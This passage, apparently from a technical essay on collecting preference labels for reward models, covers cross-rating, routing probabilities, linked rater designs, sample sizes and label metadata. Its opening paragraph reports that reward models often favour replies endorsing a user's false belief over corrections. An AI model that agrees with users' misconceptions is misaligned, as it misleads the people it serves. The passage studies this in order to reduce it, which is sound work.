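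Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for a positive average. Raters may favour a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and favour the reply that agrees with them. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when raters judge replies to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this. In their experiments on existing reward models, endorsements scored higher than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts containing a false belief. The problem is therefore common, but we can't tell from these experiments whose labels caused it.

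Cross-rating can separate the two explanations. Suppose a user says either that remote work hurts teams or that it helps them, then asks for the model's opinion. In both cases, raters see the same two responses. Y1 argues that remote work hurts teams, and Y2 argues that it helps them. The table gives invented figures for the share of raters who choose Y1.

| | Rater thinks it hurts teams | Rater thinks it helps teams |
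|---|---|---|
| User says it hurts teams | 73% | 50% |
| User says it helps teams | 60% | 35% |

When authors judge their own prompts, the user's belief is the rater's belief, so the data contain only the 73 and 35 percent cells. The top right and bottom left cells would be 73 and 35 percent, respectively, if raters cared only about agreement with the user, and 35 and 73 percent if they cared only about agreement with themselves. The authors' labels would be the same in either case. As with strict routing, only cross-ratings can fill the two missing cells.

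With all four cells, an analyst can estimate both effects from

log-odds of choosing Y1 = c + a × u + b × v

where u is 1 if the user says remote work hurts teams and −1 otherwise, v is the same for the rater's own belief, and c is the general appeal of Y1. The figures in the table correspond to c = 0.2, a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, so raters in this example respond more to their own belief than to the user's. Authors' labels alone would reveal only that a and b add up to 0.8.

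A reward model trained on the prompt authors' labels would learn that Y1 wins 73 percent of the time when the user says remote work hurts teams and 35 percent when the user says it helps, a difference of 38 points. If the company replaces the prompt authors with independent raters split evenly between the two beliefs, the figures become 62 and 48 percent, and the difference shrinks to 14 points. The conjecture of Shapira and colleagues holds in this case, although some sycophancy remains because raters also favour the user's view for its own sake.

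Independent raters can cause a different problem if they mostly agree. If all of them think remote work hurts teams, Y1 wins 73 percent of the time when the user shares that view and 60 percent when the user doesn't. The reward model then favours the raters' opinion regardless of who is asking. Independent raters also offer little protection against a misconception that most of them share.

To run this test, a company should survey raters about their beliefs before they read any responses, because a persuasive response may change what they report. It should also recruit some cross-raters who share the author's belief and some who don't. Writing a prompt may change what a person wants from the answer, and comparing authors with cross-raters who share their belief measures that effect separately from the effect of belief.

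For most products, it makes sense to let authors judge most of the comparisons and to cross-rate a random sample. The authors' labels contain information about their needs that nobody else has, and the cross-ratings show how much those labels depend on who wrote the prompt. A developer who wants only the population target has less reason to collect authors' labels.

### Sharing prompts between raters

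Community Alignment combines self-written prompts with preset ones that many people judged. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each rater started with preset prompts, then wrote their own. Either way, they chose one of four responses and continued the conversation for two to four turns, writing every message after the first themselves. For each of 2,582 preset prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Zhang and colleagues list only one rater per prompt for HH-RLHF and PRISM.

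Raters don't write the first prompt of a preset conversation, so if prompts are assigned at random, there is no backdoor path through rater traits on that turn. The path returns on the second turn, when raters write their own follow-up messages, so an analyst who wants unconfounded comparisons should use only the first turns.

#### How much of the dataset is shared

Verhoeven and colleagues report that raters received a preset opening prompt only about 2 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If at least ten people judged each of 2,582 preset prompts, those judgments make up at least 25,820 of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, or 11 percent. The share of conversations that began with a preset prompt must be higher, because each conversation has only one opening prompt but can include several comparisons. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67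 comparisons, or about 2.6 per conversation. At that rate, the dataset has roughly 90,000 conversations, and at least about 28 percent of them began with a preset prompt.

The two figures may describe different things. Verhoeven and colleagues analysed only the 17,800 conversations in the demographically balanced part of the English data, where preset prompts may be rarer. They may also have counted distinct prompts rather than judgments, which would make a low figure unsurprising because 2,582 is only about 1 percent of the number of comparisons. They also give the total number of raters as 3,196, so part of their description may come from an earlier version of the dataset. Anyone relying on the overlap should count the shared prompts in their own copy, separately for each language.

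#### What the shared prompts leave out

An AI model wrote the shared preset prompts, and the researchers told it to avoid politics, misinformation, human rights, and physical and mental health, among other subjects. When raters wrote their own prompts, the instructions suggested topics such as religion, family and politics. The preset prompts therefore largely leave out the subjects where raters' beliefs and expertise seem most likely to affect both what they ask and which answer they choose. Researchers can use these prompts to study how people disagree about a travel itinerary or a marketing slogan, but not to learn what a layperson would think of the answers to a pharmacist's question about doses.

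Comparing the same rater's choices on preset and self-written prompts would not measure the effect of writing the prompt either, because the topics also differed and the preset prompts always came first. A company could get better shared prompts by taking a random sample of self-written ones, removing personal information, and giving them to other raters with the original responses.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey that comes close to what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the gold standard, random allocation across a representative population. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, and each person judged responses to 20 prompts picked at random from 60, giving about 1,000 judgments per prompt in each country. The responses expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People within each country differed widely in which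 values they preferred, but the countries resembled one another on these everyday prompts. Recording only each rater's country would have missed most of this variation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge responses to their own prompts by different criteria.

#### Overlap in the responses

Having raters judge the same prompts helps little if the responses to each prompt are nearly the same. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from one model in the usual way, an average of 15 percent of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Labels on the other 85 percent can't show whether anyone prefers such responses. Asking the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent.

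Community Alignment used this method for three of the four first-turn responses and included an ordinary response as the fourth. This makes differences between raters easier to find, but it also changes the Borda count, because each response is compared with alternatives that users would rarely see. A developer training on such data should record how the model produced each response and may need to reweight the comparisons.

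### Routing with known probabilities

A company that needs clinicians for medical prompts can avoid strict routing by using software that sends each of these prompts to clinicians with probability 0.9, say, and otherwise to general raters. The software picks a person at random from the chosen group and saves the probabilities with the label. The probabilities can differ by subject, as long as neither group's probability is zero. If the company later changes the rule, the saved probabilities still give the correct weight for each old label.

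Even a small share helps, as the simulation on HH-RLHF showed, but the best share depends on the target. Suppose a company will collect 1,000 independent labels on technical prompts, and the target population is half experts and half novices. If w is a group's share of the target and n is its number of labels, the effective number of labels after weighting is about:

effective number = 1 / (w² / n for experts + w² / n for novices)

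| Share sent to novices | Expert labels | Novice labels | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 950 | 50 | 190 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 20% | 800 | 200 | 640 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

When all labels cost the same, the best split between experts and novices matches their shares of the target population. If the target is the general public and one person in ten is an expert, a company would send 90 percent of technical prompts to novices, nearly the opposite of what most companies do when they route by expertise. If expert labels cost more, the company should buy fewer of them, in inverse proportion to the square root of the price. For example, if an expert label costs nine times as much as a novice label, the company should buy a third as many expert labels as the target shares alone would imply.

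One objection is that novices may choose an answer with a dangerous dose because it reads well. The company can deal with this by having clinicians check each response for errors first, then asking both groups to choose between the responses that passed. The novices' labels then show which accurate explanation they prefer, and nobody has to treat their choices as evidence about safety. The check changes which pairs reach the raters, so the dataset should also include the responses that failed.

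Letting raters skip prompts can undo the randomisation. Suppose the software sends 100 technical prompts to novices, who skip 60 of them. The remaining 40 labels probably come from the more confident novices, so the recorded probability of 0.1 is no longer the probability of getting a label from a typical novice. The company should record every prompt it offers, including those that raters skip. It could also let raters answer that they can't tell which response is better, which is often true for a novice reading about drug doses and is more informative than a missing label.

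### Linking raters through shared items

Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark different essays, because a low mark may mean a weak essay or a severe examiner. Researchers in educational measurement solve it with linked designs, in which examiners mark some of the same essays. Examiners don't all have to mark every essay, as long as shared essays link any two of them, either directly or through other examiners.

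In preference data, an item is a prompt with its two responses. Suppose one response to each prompt is more detailed, and that

log-odds of choosing the detailed response = item's appeal + rater's leaning

The item's appeal is how well detail suits that prompt, and the rater's leaning is how much the person likes detail in general. Ana and Ben are pharmacists who judge technical items, and Cleo and Dev are laypeople who judge everyday ones. Under strict routing, the network has two separate parts:

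item 1 – Ana – item 2 – Ben

item 3 – Cleo – item 4 – Dev

We could add 1 to the appeal of items 3 and 4 and subtract 1 from Cleo's and Dev's leanings without changing the predicted probability of any label. More labels of the same kind would therefore never show whether detail suits the everyday items less or the laypeople like it less. If Ben also judges item 3, the network becomes connected:

item 1 – Ana – item 2 – Ben – item 3 – Cleo – item 4 – Dev

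The same change would now alter the prediction for Ben on item 3, so his choice is evidence about which explanation is right. A single choice is very weak evidence, so a real design needs many such links.

When raters judge only their own prompts, as in HH-RLHF, each rater and their prompts form a separate part of the network, unless two raters happened to write the same prompt. Community Alignment's preset prompts connect raters who worked in the same language. Connecting an Italian rater to an American one requires assuming that a prompt and its translation are the same item.

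*From Feelings to Metrics* describes a small linked design in which six raters each judged ten regular items and the same two calibration items. The shared items connect all the raters, but two items are too few to measure how any pair of raters differs. They already took up a sixth of the study's 72 judgments, so adding more would have left room for fewer regular items.

#### Why a connected network may not be enough

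Linked designs assume that a rater's leaning is the same for every item. In the earlier lung cancer example, 30 percent of general raters chose the technical answer when the prompt didn't mention a mutation, and 40 percent did when it named one. Among oncologists, 80 percent chose the technical answer when the prompt named the mutation. These three figures link both groups and both prompts, so the additive formula can predict how oncologists would judge the prompt they never saw. It predicts that 72 percent would choose the technical answer. If oncologists like technical answers only when the question is technical, the true figure could be far lower.

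Overlap is a stronger condition because it requires labels in all four cells. A company with a small budget could start by linking its groups through a few shared items, but it should send some prompts of every kind to every group before relying on the additive formula. It can then compare the formula's predictions with the labels in each cell.

### How many labels and raters to buy

Suppose a company wants to know how often novices prefer the detailed response on technical prompts, to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. For independent labels, the required number is

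n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the true share. The number is largest when p is 0.5, which gives about 384 labels.

Because labels from one person are correlated, the company has to multiply 384 by the same factor as in an audit, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each novice gives 20 labels and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the company needs about 1,114 labels from 56 people. Spreading the work over more people reduces the number of labels needed, but recruiting each person also costs money. The last column of the table assumes that recruiting one person costs as much as ten labels.

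| Labels per rater | Labels needed | Raters needed | Total cost, in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 4,224 |
| 5 | 538 | 108 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 730 | 73 | 1,460 |
| 20 | 1,114 | 56 | 1,680 |
| 50 | 2,266 | 46 | 2,760 |

Reducing the labels per rater from 20 to 10 saves 384 labels, about a third, and requires 17 more people, which lowers the total cost by about 13 percent. Reducing it further to one saves another 346 labels but makes the project nearly three times as expensive because of recruitment. If recruiting a person costs as much as F labels, the cheapest number of labels per rater is roughly the square root of F × (1 − ρ) / ρ, which is 9.5 here when F is 10. That value of F is reasonable, given that Zhang and colleagues required everyone to complete ten multi-turn training tasks before the main work and later removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

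This precision requires at least 384 × ρ raters, or about 39 people, however many labels each one gives. A company with only a dozen novices therefore can't reach it by giving them more work. The company can estimate ρ from a pilot study if it records who gave each label.

Existing datasets divide the work among raters very differently. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), 189 people labelled MultiPref, averaging about 225 examples each, while roughly 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, averaging about 75 each. HelpSteer2 therefore has less than twice as many labels as MultiPref, but if ρ were 0.1 in both, it would have the equivalent of nearly five times as many independent labels (about 8,900 versus 1,800).

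Labels on the same item are also correlated, because some detailed responses are better than others. To estimate an average over technical prompts, the company should spread the labels over many prompts and have one or two novices judge each. Measuring disagreement about a particular prompt requires many raters for that prompt. Ten raters, the minimum for Community Alignment's shared prompts, give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points for a single prompt, so those labels are useful mainly when an analyst combines many prompts.

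Comparing two groups takes more labels than measuring one. To estimate the difference between experts and novices to within 5 points, the company needs about 768 independent labels from each group. It needs fewer if both groups judge the same items, because differences in quality between items then affect both groups alike and largely cancel out.

### What to record with each label

The company should save this information when it collects the label, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later:

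- Rater identifier: an arbitrary number that stays the same across all of a person's labels. A separate, protected file should link it to the person's traits, vendor and recruitment wave, which can be hard to tell apart from a trait such as education.
- Author: the identifier of whoever wrote the prompt, or a code for a preset prompt. In a conversation, each message needs its own author, and each earlier response needs the identifier of the person who chose it.
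- Routing rule: the groups that could have received the prompt, the probability of sending it to each, and any raters who skipped it.
- Instruction: the exact wording that the rater saw, including whether to report their own preference or guess the author's.
- Model version: the model and sampling method behind each response, along with any stored memories that the model received about the user.
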